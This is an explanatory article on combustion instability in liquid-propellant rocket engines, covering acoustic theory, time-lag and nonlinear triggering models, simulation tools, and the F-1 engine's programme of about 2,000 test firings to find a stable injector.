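# Combustion instability in rocket engines: can simulation replace full-scale firing?

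## What combustion instability is and how it destroys an engine

Combustion instability is a pressure oscillation in a rocket engine's combustion chamber that draws its energy from the burning propellants. In a mild case, the engine runs rough. In a severe case, the pressure swings by more than its average value hundreds or thousands of times a second, and the engine can melt or burst in a fraction of a second. The best-known case is the F-1, the kerosene and liquid-oxygen engine of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Its developers made about 2,000 full-scale firings in a programme to cure the instability, according to *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993). Engineers still fire real hardware to confirm that a new engine is stable. Whether theory, simulation or automated design could replace these firings depends on how well anyone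 can calculate what happens to the propellants between the pumps and the nozzle.

### From the pumps to the nozzle

A liquid-propellant engine burns a fuel with an oxidizer, both carried as liquids in the vehicle's tanks. Pumps raise them above the pressure of the combustion chamber so that they flow in. In the F-1, a single turbine, driven by hot gas from a small separate burner, supplied about 40 megawatts to the two pumps. Kerosene left its pump at 12.9 megapascals and oxygen at 11.0, while the chamber was at about 7.8 megapascals, or 77 times atmospheric pressure. Seventy percent of the kerosene ran through the tubes that formed the chamber wall, to cool them, before it reached the injector.

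The injector is the plate at the head of the chamber through which fuel and oxidizer enter and begin to mix. The F-1's injector was a metre across, with concentric rings of drilled holes that carried fuel and oxygen alternately. Pairs of holes were angled slightly toward each other, so two jets of the same liquid collided just below the plate and spread into a fan of spray. In the flight version of the F-1, the kerosene entered at about 17 metres per second and the oxygen at about 41. Many hydrogen engines instead use coaxial elements, in which a sleeve of hydrogen surrounds a central stream of oxygen.

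Liquid propellants have to evaporate before they burn, and the two evaporate at different rates. According to Oefelein and Yang, the oxygen finished evaporating less than 8 centimetres from the injector face, while kerosene droplets, initially around 0.4 millimetres wide, lasted for about 25 centimetres. Further downstream, streaks of fuel vapor and oxygen kept mixing and burning. The gas reached about 3,570 kelvin. It then accelerated through the nozzle's narrow throat, turning much of its heat into motion, and left the nozzle at about 1,570 kelvin.

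Each second the F-1 chamber took in 742 kilograms of kerosene and 1,784 of oxygen. Kerosene yields about 43 megajoules per kilogram when it burns completely, so the fuel carried about 32 gigawatts of chemical power. The engine released less than that because it ran with excess fuel. Smaller chambers can release just as much power for their volume. *Exploration of combustion instability triggering using Large Eddy Simulation* (Urbano, Selle and colleagues, 2016) stud.ies a hydrogen-oxygen research chamber at the German test site of Lampoldshausen. The chamber is 8 centimetres wide and a little over 20 long, and it produces up to 86 megawatts in a volume of roughly one litre.

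### The feedback loop

Suppose the pressure rises slightly near one part of the injector. The rise spreads as a sound wave and reflects back off the chamber walls. Because the chamber is closed and has hard walls, it resonates at certain frequencies, as an organ pipe does. The wave disturbs the burning each time it passes, and it can do this in several ways.

One way a pressure wave can affect combustion is by changing the flow through the injector holes, which depends on the pressure difference across them. On the fuel side of one late F-1 injector, that difference was 655 kilopascals, about 8 percent of the chamber pressure, so the crest of a wave with an amplitude of 8 percent momentarily cancels it. Inertia keeps the liquid in the hole moving, but its flow drops and then surges, and the extra fuel burns a little later.

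The wave also pushes gas sideways. Near the injector face, this shifts the fuel fans relative to the oxygen fans. Where oxygen vapor is still unevenly spread around the chamber, the shift changes how much fuel has oxygen to burn with. A few centimetres further on, gas rushing past droplets tears them into smaller ones, which evaporate and burn faster. Beyond that, where everything is vapor, the wave mixes the streaks of fuel and oxygen. Oefelein and Yang assign these three mechanisms to three successive regions of the F-1 chamber. All three could operate at once, which is a large part of why the problem is hard to calculate.

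Whatever the route, the rate of heat release fluctuates. Heat makes gas expand. If the extra expansion comes while the pressure is high, it raises the peak pressure, and the stronger wave then disturbs the burning more on its next pass. Meanwhile, the wave loses some energy as sound escaping through the nozzle, and friction and eddies turn some into heat. The oscillation grows when the flame supplies more energy to the wave per cycle than these losses remove.

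Designers can change either side of that balance. According to NASA's design guide *Liquid Rocket Engine Combustion Stabilization Devices* (1974), baffles weaken the coupling between wave and flame, while acoustic absorbers increase the damping. Baffles are metal blades that stand out from the injector face and obstruct sideways gas motion. Acoustic absorbers are cavities that open into the chamber.

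### The Rayleigh criterion

The rule about timing goes back to the English physicist Lord Rayleigh, who worked on sound that heat sustains, well before there were liquid-propellant rockets: Rayleigh, in *The explanation of certain acoustical phenomena* (1878). An oscillation gains energy when heat is released mostly while the pressure is high, and loses energy when heat is released mostly while the pressure is low. Write p′ for the departure of the pressure from its average and q′ for the departure of the heat release rate (per unit volume) from its average. The criterion concerns the sign of their product, added up over the chamber and over one cycle. Urbano and colleagues use it in this form:

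R = (1/T) · (γ − 1)/(γp₀) · ∫∫ p′q′ dV dt

T is the period of the oscillation, V is the flame's volume, p₀ is the average pressure, and γ is the ratio of the gas's specific heats, about 1.2 for rocket exhaust. R is the rate at which the flame adds energy to the sound.

Whether heat release drives or damps a pressure wave depends on its timing. Suppose the pressure varies as P cos ωt and the heat release follows it with a lag φ, as Q cos(ωt − φ). The average of their product over a cycle is ½PQ cos φ, which is positive for any lag shorter than a quarter of a cycle. At 500 hertz a cycle lasts 2 milliseconds, so heat that arrives within 0.5 milliseconds of the pressure peak drives the wave, heat that arrives 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds late damps it, and heat that arrives later than that drives it again because it is close to the next peak. The F-1's oxygen jets travelled 2 centimetres in half a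 millisecond, so shifting where the propellants burn by a centimetre or two may be enough to turn a damping flame into a driving one. Urbano and colleagues describe real engines as sensitive to details as small as the thickness of the lip between two propellant streams.

A pressure wave grows only if R exceeds the losses, so a positive R is necessary but not sufficient. Urbano and colleagues simulated the Lampoldshausen chamber at two operating points, starting pressure waves of various strengths. R was positive in every run, but the wave died away in one run where R reached 66 kilowatts. In the run where the wave grew and sustained itself, R reached 143 kilowatts, which is still less than 0.2 percent of the chamber's thermal power. To predict stability from first principles, an engineer therefore has to accurately calculate the small difference between R and the losses, both of which are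 small compared with that power.

The criterion also takes q′ as given, which leaves out the hardest part, predicting how the flame responds to the wave. The time-lag theories of the 1950s were an attempt to model that response with two adjustable numbers.

### Chugging, buzz and acoustic modes

Engineers classify the oscillations by what takes part in them. The standard handbook, *Liquid Propellant Rocket Combustion Instability* (edited by Harrje and Reardon, 1972), covers high-frequency instability separately from the low- and intermediate-frequency kinds.

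In low-frequency instability, or chugging, the pressure rises and falls nearly together throughout the chamber, usually at no more than about 200 hertz. High chamber pressure slows the flow from the feed system. The reduced flow lowers the chamber pressure after a delay, which is the time the propellants take to evaporate and burn. The flow then recovers, and the cycle repeats. A larger pressure drop across the injector generally cures chugging but requires heavier pumps.

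Intermediate instability, often called buzz, involves waves in the propellant lines and manifolds. Its frequency is typically several hundred hertz and does not match any of the chamber's own resonances. However, the F-1's engineers used "buzz" for a mild 500-hertz oscillation even though it had the phase pattern of a chamber resonance.

High-frequency instability is the kind that destroys engines. It locks on to an acoustic mode of the chamber, one of the patterns in which the enclosed gas can resonate. Longitudinal modes run between the injector and the nozzle, and radial modes run between the axis and the wall. In tangential modes, the pressure varies around the circumference. The lowest, called the first tangential mode, has high pressure on one side of the chamber and low pressure on the other. The gas may slosh back and forth across a fixed diameter (a standing wave), or the high-pressure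 region may travel around the wall (a spinning wave), as it did in the F-1. Radial and tangential modes are together called transverse modes.

"High frequency" is relative to the size of the chamber. The first transverse mode has a frequency of about 10,000 hertz in the 8-centimetre chamber at Lampoldshausen and about 500 hertz in the metre-wide F-1. In a smaller engine, 500 hertz would suggest buzz.

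### Why transverse waves melt hardware

The absolute temperature of the gas in an F-1 chamber was roughly twice the melting point of the surrounding metal. The wall survived because fuel flowing through its tubes carried heat away, and a thin layer of slower, cooler fluid separated the metal from the flame. The engine reinforced this layer with a film of liquid kerosene, which used 3.2 percent of the fuel in the final design. During steady running, the hot gas flowed past this layer toward the nozzle and left it mostly in place.

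A transverse wave drives gas around the wall and across the injector face. For a simple sound wave, the peak gas speed is (p′/p₀)·(c/γ), where p′ is the wave's pressure amplitude, p₀ is the chamber pressure, c is the speed of sound and γ is the ratio of specific heats. With c near 1,270 metres per second, a wave with an amplitude of 10 percent of the chamber pressure moves gas back and forth about 500 times a second, at a peak speed of about 100 metres per second. That is more than twice the speed of the oxygen jets. This motion thins the cool layer and tears the liquid film, so more heat reaches the metal than the cooling system can remove. Urbano and colleagues describe the result as melted walls, failure and sometimes an explosion.

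Twenty of 44 early F-1 firings between January 1959 and May 1960 went unstable, with pressure swings well above 100 percent of the average. The injector face burned in all twenty, and the erosion marks suggested strong radial gas motion. Oefelein and Yang attribute repeated pressure surges in later tests largely to pockets of liquid fuel that waves had thrown from the wall film into the flame.

The mechanical load is severe too. The average pressure exerted about 6 million newtons on the F-1's injector face, close to the thrust of the whole engine. A tangential wave as large as the average pressure nearly doubles the load at one edge of the plate and almost removes it from the other, then reverses the two. Urbano and colleagues rank transverse modes as the most dangerous because they lose little energy to their surroundings.

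### Spontaneous and triggered instability

Combustion instability can be spontaneous or triggered. In spontaneous instability, oscillations grow out of the ordinary noise of combustion. In triggered instability, the engine runs smoothly until a large enough disturbance starts an oscillation that does not die out. Triggered instability is more dangerous because an engine can run smoothly through many firings before the problem appears.

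Both appear in an equation that Rayleigh, in *On Maintained Vibrations*, analysed for vibrating systems in general. In modern notation, for a displacement x,

x″ + κx′ + κ′(x′)³ + n²x = 0

where primes on x mean rates of change, n sets the frequency, κ is the ordinary damping and κ′ is a correction that matters only when the motion is large. Over a full cycle, gains and losses balance at the amplitude A for which κ + ¾κ′n²A² = 0. Such an amplitude exists only if κ and κ′ have opposite signs.

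If κ is negative and κ′ positive, small vibrations grow and large ones shrink until both settle at A. This is spontaneous instability, and the steady oscillation it ends in is called a limit cycle. If κ is positive and κ′ negative, A becomes a threshold, so vibrations smaller than A die out and larger ones grow. The equation predicts that this growth never ends, but in a real chamber some further loss stops it and the oscillation settles into a limit cycle, unless the engine fails first.

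The simulations of the Lampoldshausen chamber showed the threshold pattern at one operating point. Initial waves below about 11 percent of the chamber pressure faded, while larger ones grew into a limit cycle with a root-mean-square pressure of up to 15 percent of the average, whatever the strength of the initial push. The real chamber began oscillating at that operating point without a deliberate push, so the simulations reproduced the oscillation but perhaps not how it started.

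In a bomb test, engineers check for triggered instability by setting off a small explosive charge in the chamber during a firing and watching whether the oscillation dies out. On the F-1 the charge held 13.5 grains of powder, a little under a gram, and the first pressure pulse was about as large as the average chamber pressure. The time the engine takes to return to smooth burning is its damp time. An engine is dynamically stable if it recovers from a large disturbance within a set time, which for the F-1 was 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles at 500 hertz. An engine can fail this test even if it never becomes unstable on its own. One interim F-1 injector accumulated 11,040 seconds of firing without a spontaneous instability but still failed to recover consistently from the bomb.

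### Predicting the pitch of the F-1

The frequency of an acoustic mode ought to be the easiest thing to predict, since it requires no knowledge of the flame's response. In a rigid cylinder of diameter D, filled with uniform gas, the pressure of the first tangential mode varies along the radius r as the Bessel function J₁(2πfr/c). Gas cannot move through the wall, so the slope of J₁ must be zero there, and this first happens when the quantity in parentheses equals 1.841. With r = D/2 the result is

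f = 1.841c/(πD)

For the F-1, D is 1.0 metre. Fully burned gas at 3,570 kelvin, with a molar mass of about 22.5 grams per mole and γ near 1.22, has a sound speed of about 1,270 metres per second. The formula therefore gives a frequency of about 750 hertz, but most F-1 tests showed oscillations at 440 to 540 hertz.

Baffles account for part of the gap. The gas oscillated at about 540 hertz with flat-faced injectors and at 440 to 460 with comparable baffled ones, and the frequency fell further with longer baffles or more compartments. Oefelein and Yang suggest that gas moving from side to side had to take a longer path around the baffle tips. The flat-faced injectors had no baffles, so this cannot explain why their frequency was already about 200 hertz too low.

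That larger discrepancy more likely arose because much of the chamber did not contain fully burned gas. The first 25 centimetres of the F-1 held oxygen vapor and evaporating kerosene, and sound travels more slowly in cold, heavy gas. The formula would give 540 hertz if the effective sound speed were about 920 metres per second. For gas of the same composition, the absolute temperature would then be a little over half that of fully burned gas.

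Urbano and colleagues demonstrated the effect in their much smaller hydrogen chamber. They calculated its acoustic modes with two sound-speed maps from the same simulation, one from smooth running and one from the oscillating state, in which the flames were shorter. Changing only the map moved one mode from 19,950 to 21,800 hertz. If burned gas with a sound speed near 1,600 metres per second filled the chamber, its first tangential mode would be at about 11,700 hertz. The frequency measured in the firing was 10,260 hertz. The estimate is too high, as it was for the F-1, but the relative error is less than half as large.

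One odd F-1 result fits the same explanation. A flat injector, from a series with the outermost rings of holes removed to leave a wide gap at the wall, oscillated at 700 hertz, close to the simple prediction. Removing those rings would have taken cold propellant away from the region where the first tangential mode has its largest pressure swings. Oefelein and Yang do not make this connection, and they report no sound speeds for the F-1 chamber, so the role of cool gas in that engine remains an inference.

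## What the equations of acoustic theory can predict

The formula for the first tangential mode predicts the wave's frequency but doesn't include the flame, so it can't predict whether the wave will grow. To determine that, theorists add up the wave's energy gains and losses. For small waves, every term in this sum is fairly easy to write down except the flame's response, and much of the theory's history consists of attempts to work out that term.

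### Driving, losses and the growth rate

Gas accelerates from high pressure toward low pressure, and its pressure rises when something compresses or heats it. For a wave that is small compared with the average pressure, and leaving out the steady flow toward the nozzle, these two facts become

ρ₀ ∂u′/∂t = −∇p′

∂p′/∂t + γp₀ ∇·u′ = (γ − 1)q′

Here ρ₀ is the average density and u′ is the gas velocity in the wave. ∇p′ is the slope of the pressure in space, and ∇·u′ is the rate at which the gas spreads out. The other symbols mean what they did in the Rayleigh criterion. Multiplying the upper equation by u′ and the lower one by p′/(γp₀), then adding, gives

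∂/∂t [½ρ₀u′² + p′²/(2γp₀)] + ∇·(p′u′) = (γ − 1)p′q′/(γp₀)

The square bracket holds the wave's energy per unit volume, part of it in motion and part in compression. The product p′u′ is the energy the wave carries from place to place, including out through the boundaries. On the right is the flame's contribution. Summed over the chamber and averaged over a cycle, and with friction added to the losses, the equation becomes

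dE/dt = R − L

where E is the wave's energy, R is the power it gains from the flame and L is the power it loses. Energy goes as the square of amplitude, so the amplitude changes as e^(αt), with

α = (R − L)/(2E)

This α is the growth rate. For small waves, R and L are both proportional to E, so α is a fixed number for each mode. Each loss therefore has its own decay rate, and an engineer can subtract all of these from the flame's driving rate.

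The wave loses energy as sound escapes through the nozzle, and a little more to friction and heat conduction in a thin layer of gas at the walls. Droplets are too heavy to follow the gas as it oscillates, so drag turns some of the motion into heat, though they may also feed the wave by evaporating faster. Baffles raise L by forcing the gas around their edges, where it sheds eddies, and lower R by weakening the sideways motion near the injector.

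The F-1 had to damp a pressure pulse within 45 milliseconds. If that means reducing the pulse to a tenth of its original amplitude, α had to be about −51 per second, a loss of roughly 10 percent of the amplitude in each cycle at 500 hertz. If α were +51 per second instead, a wave of 1 percent of the chamber pressure would reach 100 percent in about 90 milliseconds, assuming it kept growing at the same rate.

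### The time-lag theory

The best-known way to fill in the missing entry comes from Luigi Crocco and Sin-I Cheng of Princeton University. Before a drop of propellant burns, it breaks up, heats, evaporates and mixes, and in the mid-1950s nobody could describe that sequence quantitatively. *Theory of Combustion Instability in Liquid Propellant Rocket Motors* therefore replaced it with a single step, in which an element of propellant stays unchanged for a time τ after injection and then turns all at once into burned gas. Crocco and Cheng argued that reaction rates rise steeply with temperature, so most of the change happens near the end of the sequence.

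With this step, burning can fluctuate even when the injectors deliver propellant perfectly steadily. Higher pressure speeds up the preparation, so elements injected later partly catch up with those ahead of them, and more propellant burns at once. Suppose the preparation runs at a rate f that rises by n percent for each 1 percent rise in pressure, and that an element burns when its accumulated preparation reaches a fixed total. An element burning at time t has been accumulating since t − τ. For the total to stay fixed from one element to the next, the burning rate has to vary as f(t)/f(t − τ). For small waves this ratio gives

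q′/q₀ = n[p′(t) − p′(t − τ)]/p₀

where q₀ is the average heat release rate. The number n is called the interaction index.

If the pressure varies as cos ωt, the average of p′q′ over a cycle is proportional to n(1 − cos ωτ). At 500 hertz the driving is greatest when τ is 1 millisecond, because the delayed term then has the opposite sign to the pressure and subtracting it doubles the effect. The driving is half as great at 0.5 milliseconds and zero at 2 milliseconds, a full cycle, where the two terms cancel. It is never negative, so in this theory the flame cannot damp a wave.

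Suppose a chamber's maximum driving rate at 500 hertz is 100 per second and its losses total 60 per second. Whether an oscillation grows or decays then depends on the delay.

| Delay τ (milliseconds) | 1 − cos ωτ | Driving rate (per second) | Growth rate α (per second) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 15 | −45 | stable |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 50 | −10 | stable |
| 0.60 | 1.31 | 65 | +5 | unstable |
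| 1.00 | 2.00 | 100 | +40 | unstable |
| 1.40 | 1.31 | 65 | +5 | unstable |
| 1.50 | 1.00 | 50 | −10 | stable |
| 2.00 | 0.00 | 0 | −60 | stable |

Increasing the delay from 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds changes the prediction from stable to unstable. In that extra 0.1 milliseconds, an F-1 oxygen jet moves only about 4 millimetres. In the Lampoldshausen chamber, where the first tangential mode is near 10,000 hertz, an error of only 0.005 milliseconds would reverse the prediction. Errors in n matter too, since lowering n by 10 percent at a delay of 0.6 milliseconds makes the chamber in the table stable.

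The theory is more useful for comparing modes. In a cylinder of uniform gas whose first tangential mode is at 500 hertz, the second tangential mode is at about 830 hertz and the first radial mode at about 1,040. An injector with a delay of 1 millisecond drives the first tangential mode at full strength, the second tangential mode at about a quarter of that, and the radial mode hardly at all. Halving the delay would move the strongest driving to 1,000 hertz, close to the radial mode. An engineer who roughly knows the delay can therefore tell which modes to worry about.

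Real propellant elements have different delays. If the delays are scattered around 1 millisecond with a standard deviation of 0.3 milliseconds, averaging over them lowers the peak driving at 500 hertz by about 18 percent. The same scatter around 2 milliseconds produces some driving, whereas a single 2-millisecond delay produces none. Crocco and Cheng cover this scatter and combustion distributed along the chamber in separate sections of their book. Including the scatter makes the model more realistic, but requires a whole distribution of delays as input instead of a single value.

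### Where n and τ come from

The theory does not supply the values of n and τ. To find them, engineers can fire a chamber, vary its length or something else that shifts its frequency, and record where oscillations start and stop. At each boundary, driving equals losses and the growth rate is zero, which gives one relation between n and τ. Two boundaries are enough to solve for both, provided n and τ are the same at each. Any error in the estimated losses changes the fitted n, so n partly reflects errors elsewhere in the model.

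Fitted this way, the theory can describe an engine well and interpolate between firings of similar hardware. A new injector needs a new fit, because different holes produce different droplets and therefore different values of n and τ. Urbano and colleagues call the approach "essentially phenomenological" for this reason. Even one injector may need several fits for different pressures and mixture ratios. The Lampoldshausen chamber ran stably at 70 bar with four kilograms of oxygen to each kilogram of hydrogen, but oscillated at 80 bar with six.

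The single step also assumes that the chamber contains only liquid droplets and fully burned gas. Crocco and Cheng accepted that this would introduce errors where propellants evaporate early and stay unburned for a while, as oxygen did near the F-1's injector. Longitudinal oscillations in efficient rockets generally had frequencies below the organ-pipe value for burned gas. Some engineers took this as proof that the gas was much cooler near the injector, but Crocco and Cheng calculated that the shape of the nozzle alone could lower the frequency considerably. A low frequency is therefore weak evidence of cool gas, though their calculation was for waves running along the chamber and does not show why the F-1's tangential mode was so low.

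### Large waves and the triggering threshold

Everything so far is linear, meaning that a wave twice as large produces twice the response. In a linear model, a wave that grows at all grows forever, and one that decays does so from any starting size. In an engine, growth eventually levels off, and a large disturbance can grow where a small one would decay. Linear models therefore cannot predict triggering or the amplitude of a limit cycle (Campa and Juniper, 2012).

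Fred Culick of the California Institute of Technology extended the theory to larger waves. He wrote the pressure as a sum of the chamber's acoustic modes, each with an amplitude that changes in time. Each mode then behaves like a mass on a spring, with

η″ + ω²η = F

where η is the mode's amplitude, ω is its natural frequency and F collects everything that pushes on it, including products of the amplitudes of other modes. This reduces a problem in three-dimensional gas flow to a handful of coupled oscillators.

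The product terms in the equations let energy pass between modes. The crest of a large sound wave travels faster than its trough, so the wave steepens, which transfers energy to higher frequencies. If the modes at those frequencies lose energy faster than they gain it, the transfer can stop the growth and produce a limit cycle. Longitudinal modes exchange energy easily because their frequencies are close to whole-number multiples of the lowest, which is not true of the transverse modes of a cylinder.

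Steepening does not explain triggering, although both depend on amplitude. According to Juniper (2012), most early studies of triggering combined nonlinear gas motion with a linear flame and concluded that the gas motion could not account for triggering, even with terms up to the third power of the amplitude. Yang, Kim and Culick, in *Third-Order Nonlinear Acoustic Waves and Triggering of Pressure Oscillations in Combustion Chambers*, likewise found that third-order acoustics changed the limiting amplitude but had little influence on triggering.

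Models produced triggering once theorists made the flame's response nonlinear. Juniper describes two ways to do this. One adds products such as the square of the fluctuating velocity. The other makes burning depend on the speed of the gas regardless of its direction, so the response contains |u| instead of u. The second makes physical sense for liquid propellants, because gas flowing sideways past a droplet breaks it up equally well from either side. The triggering threshold therefore depends mainly on how a flame responds to a strong wave, which theorists know even less about than its response to a weak one.

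A single equation shows why this defeats a linear analysis. Let A be the wave's amplitude as a fraction of the chamber pressure, and suppose that

dA/dt = −kA(1 − A²/A₁²)(1 − A²/A₂²)

where A₁ is the threshold and A₂, which is larger, is the limit cycle. The simulations of the Lampoldshausen chamber suggest values of about 0.11 for A₁ and 0.21 for A₂, the latter being the peak of a simple wave whose root-mean-square pressure is 15 percent of the average. At an amplitude of 0.01 the brackets are almost exactly 1 and the wave decays at the rate k. At 0.10 it decays at only about 13 percent of that rate, and at 0.15 it grows.

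A linear calculation gives only k. An engine with a threshold of 11 percent, one with a threshold of 80 percent and one with no threshold could all have the same k, but only the last would be sure to recover from the F-1's bomb, whose first pulse was about 100 percent of the chamber pressure. An engine must damp small waves strongly to be dynamically stable, but that damping is not enough for an engineer to certify it.

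More recent theory tries to calculate the threshold without a freely chosen delay. In *Two-Time-Variable Perturbation Theory for Liquid-Rocket Combustion Instability*, Sirignano and Krieg analyzed the first tangential mode of a chamber with many coaxial injectors. They separated the fast time of the oscillation from the slow time over which its amplitude changes, and based the combustion delay on the time the propellants need to mix. Their analysis covers spontaneous and triggered instability, and gives a critical initial amplitude for the triggered kind. The delay then has a physical basis, but the predicted amplitude is only as reliable as the mixing model.

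### Flame transfer functions

Instead of assuming a delay, an engineer can disturb a flame and record what it does. The usual method varies the flow into the flame at a single frequency, measures the resulting variation in heat release, and repeats this at other frequencies. The flame transfer function is the ratio of the two,

F(ω) = (q̂/q₀)/(û/u₀)

where û and q̂ are the fluctuations in inflow velocity and heat release at frequency ω, and u₀ and q₀ are the averages. F is a complex number. Its size gives the strength of the response and its angle gives the delay, both of which can differ at every frequency. The n–τ model is a similar response with its form fixed in advance and only two numbers left to adjust.

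Researchers can also apply the disturbance in a large-eddy simulation, which follows the larger turbulent motions in time and models the smaller ones. In *Low-Order Modeling and High-Fidelity Simulations for the Prediction of Combustion Instabilities*, Laurent (2020) simulated one coaxial flame of methane and oxygen from Mascotte, a French test rig. He varied the fuel flow at several frequencies and amplitudes and computed a transfer function from the response. This avoids the largest objection to n–τ theory, since nobody has to fire the engine first. But a tangential wave in a full engine also pushes flames sideways and into their neighbours, which varying the fuel flow of one flame does not reproduce.

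When the flame's response also depends on the size of the disturbance, F becomes a flame describing function, F(ω, A), and the engineer calculates the growth rate for each amplitude A. As A rises, a change in the growth rate from negative to positive marks a threshold, and a change from positive to negative marks a limit cycle. Boudy, Schuller and colleagues say the method suits burners in which the flame responds nonlinearly but the sound waves remain linear. Treating the waves as linear may be acceptable near a threshold of 11 percent, but it is hard to defend for the F-1's worst oscillations, in which the pressure swings were larger than the average pressure.

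### Helmholtz solvers and acoustic networks

A transfer function describes a flame, and the engineer still has to put it in a chamber. A Helmholtz solver does this by dividing the chamber into small cells and solving the wave equation one frequency at a time:

∇·(c₀²∇p̂) + ω²p̂ = iω(γ − 1)q̂

The solver takes the chamber's shape, its boundary conditions, a map of the sound speed c₀ and a rule for calculating the heat-release fluctuation q̂ from the acoustic wave. For each mode, it returns the pressure pattern p̂ and a complex number ω, whose real part gives the frequency and whose imaginary part is the growth rate.

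Urbano and colleagues applied a solver of this kind, AVSP, to the Lampoldshausen chamber with the flame term q̂ set to zero. They used the modes' frequencies and shapes to identify the oscillation in their large-eddy simulation. Without the flame term, the solver could not predict whether the chamber was stable, but they cite work in which the same solver, supplied with flame responses, predicted the stability of simpler systems, including some with turbulent swirling flames of the kind found in gas turbines.

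Acoustic networks need even less computation. They break the engine into ducts, cavities and flames, and describe each with a few equations. Many represent the pressure in a cavity as a sum of the modes it would have with rigid walls. Laurent pointed out that this gives the wrong velocity wherever the boundary is really an opening or a porous liner, because gas cannot move through a rigid wall and each mode therefore has zero velocity there. He built the sum from a larger, overlapping set of modes that does not have this restriction, and put the method into a code called STORM. This improves only the acoustic half of the problem, which was already modelled better than the flame.

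*On the two approaches for the combustion instability predictions* (January 2025) compared a network supplied with simulated flame responses with a large-eddy simulation of the whole combustor, for a chamber with long flames. The network gave a growth rate for each mode directly, whereas in the full simulation the investigators had to watch whether an oscillation developed. The flame also behaved differently in the two calculations. It followed the imposed disturbance when the investigators forced it separately, but followed the chamber's own acoustics in the full simulation, where the region of fluctuating heat release also widened sooner. A transfer function measured on an isolated flame may therefore be slightly wrong for the same flame inside an oscillating chamber.

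Researchers are still working on the flame's response in 2026. *Bayesian inference of flame impulse responses* (2026) infers the response from data, with a stated uncertainty. An impulse response is the heat release that follows one brief disturbance, and it contains the same information as a linear transfer function. For the chamber in the table above, a best estimate of 0.55 milliseconds for the delay would imply stability, but if the standard error were 0.05 milliseconds, there would be about a 40 percent chance that the chamber was unstable. *Coupled thermoacoustic resolvent analysis of a model two-stream coaxial combustor* (2026) applies resolvent analysis to a simplified version of a common rocket injector. This method starts from the average flow and calculates which small disturbances the flow amplifies most at each frequency. Because it is linear, it cannot supply a triggering threshold.

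### Before the first firing

For a new engine, these tools can predict the pressure patterns of the modes with some confidence, which helps designers decide where to put baffles, absorbers and pressure sensors. The predicted frequencies are less accurate because they depend on a realistic map of the sound speed, which requires knowing where the propellants burn. Theory can also show whether stability should improve or worsen if a designer adds damping or shifts a mode away from the frequencies the flame drives most strongly.

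A designer cannot tell from any of this whether an untried injector will be stable, how large a disturbance it can survive, or how violent the oscillation will be if it cannot survive one. Harrje and Reardon's 1972 handbook, which collected the theory of the time, covers the use of analytical models in design but also the experimental evaluation of stability. In 1993, Oefelein and Yang wrote that data from full-scale engine tests were the largest and most reliable source of information for designing better combustion devices. More than four decades after the handbook, Urbano and colleagues still judged that the accumulated models and experiments helped engineering design but could not predict instability.

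## The F-1 engine: two thousand firings to find a stable injector

When combustion instability began destroying F-1 engines in 1962, time-lag theory was several years old, and Luigi Crocco, who co-developed it, advised on the engine. Neither he nor anyone else could calculate which injector would be stable. Rocketdyne, the company that built the F-1, looked for a stable injector by changing the hardware and firing it again, often with a bomb in the chamber. The search took four years and about 2,000 full-scale firings.

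### The failures that started the search

Rocketdyne had early warning of instability, which occurred in 20 of the 44 injector tests of 1959 and 1960. Those tests ran at only about two-thirds of the thrust that the F-1 eventually needed. McCutcheon (2021), in *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution*, reports a lower rate for early engine tests below that same thrust, with seven brief instabilities in about 10 percent of firings. The two figures probably describe different firings. Oefelein and Yang counted injector tests on cheap, heavy hardware, whereas McCutcheon describes an engine with a sensor that shut it down when combustion became rough.

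On 26 May 1962, an F-1 ran for its full duration at rated thrust for the first time. A month later, an instability blew both fuel lines off an engine, which then burned up in the oxygen that kept flowing. McCutcheon counts ten more episodes of instability, two of which destroyed the engine. In a 1971 interview with a historian of the Saturn rockets (*Thomson, Jerry*, University of Alabama in Huntsville), Jerry Thomson, who chaired NASA's committee on the problem, remembered seven explosions.

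The Moon programme had no other engine of this size. In January 1963 Brainerd Holmes, who ran crewed spaceflight at NASA, asked whether it was time to start work on a backup, according to NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023). Thomson recalled that Holmes was ready to ask Congress for a solid-fuel motor, and that he asked each engineer in the room whether they would solve the problem. The engineers persuaded him to carry on with the F-1.

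By then Rocketdyne had begun Project First, which ran from October 1962 to September 1966. The project included about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the F-1's development. Its goals were to produce a dynamically stable F-1 on schedule and to find out which features make a liquid-propellant engine stable. Thomson put the cost of solving the problem at thirty-something million dollars. NASA records an additional contract of $22 million in July 1964, but it also paid for other hardware and services, so the cost of fixing the instability alone is uncertain.

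In November 1962, Wernher von Braun, who directed the NASA centre responsible for the rocket, told headquarters that ten years of research had not produced criteria for designing a stable injector. The industry had therefore adopted "almost a completely empirical approach", he said. He added that a cure for one engine usually did not work on another.

### Eighteen suspects

A committee at Rocketdyne, led by Paul Castenholz and Dan Klute, began by reconstructing the engine's history and listing everything that might cause the instability. The list in *History*, Rocketdyne's running account of the project, has 18 entries, including the stiffness of the nozzle, the temperature of the chamber wall, gas pockets in the feed system and the spacing of the injection holes. With a theory good enough to design with, the committee could have ruled out most of these immediately.

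One committee member then proposed that a transverse wave carried burning gas sideways, shattered the droplets and could blow out the flame. If so, flame holders in the chamber might help. Another argued that hot gas flowing back toward the injector acted as a pilot light for the fresh propellants. The committee also reviewed acoustic theory and found that it did not explain the F-1's data.

Baffles were the most contentious subject. Rocketdyne had used them to stabilize the Atlas and H-1 engines, but in late 1962 the most promising F-1 injector had a flat face with no baffles. The committee correctly concluded that baffles weakened the gas motion, but it also concluded that they raised its frequency, when in practice they lowered it.

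### Three injectors to start from

Rocketdyne started with three existing injectors. Two used a pattern called 5U, in which the fuel holes came in pairs and the oxygen holes in threes. One 5U injector had a flat face, and the other had baffles 7.6 centimetres long, which divided the space next to the face into 13 compartments. The third, the double-row cluster, had similar baffles but arranged its fuel and oxygen rings in double rows.

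All three went unstable spontaneously and stayed unstable until the propellants stopped flowing. The oscillations reached about 150 percent of the average chamber pressure in the flat-faced 5U, 65 percent in the baffled 5U and 400 percent in the double-row cluster. An oscillation of 400 percent must consist of tall, narrow spikes, because gas pressure cannot fall below zero.

Of the two 5U injectors, the baffled one went unstable more often, but its oscillations were less likely to wreck the engine. Rocketdyne worked on both until June 1963, when it chose the baffled version for the preliminary flight-rating test, the first of three formal milestones.

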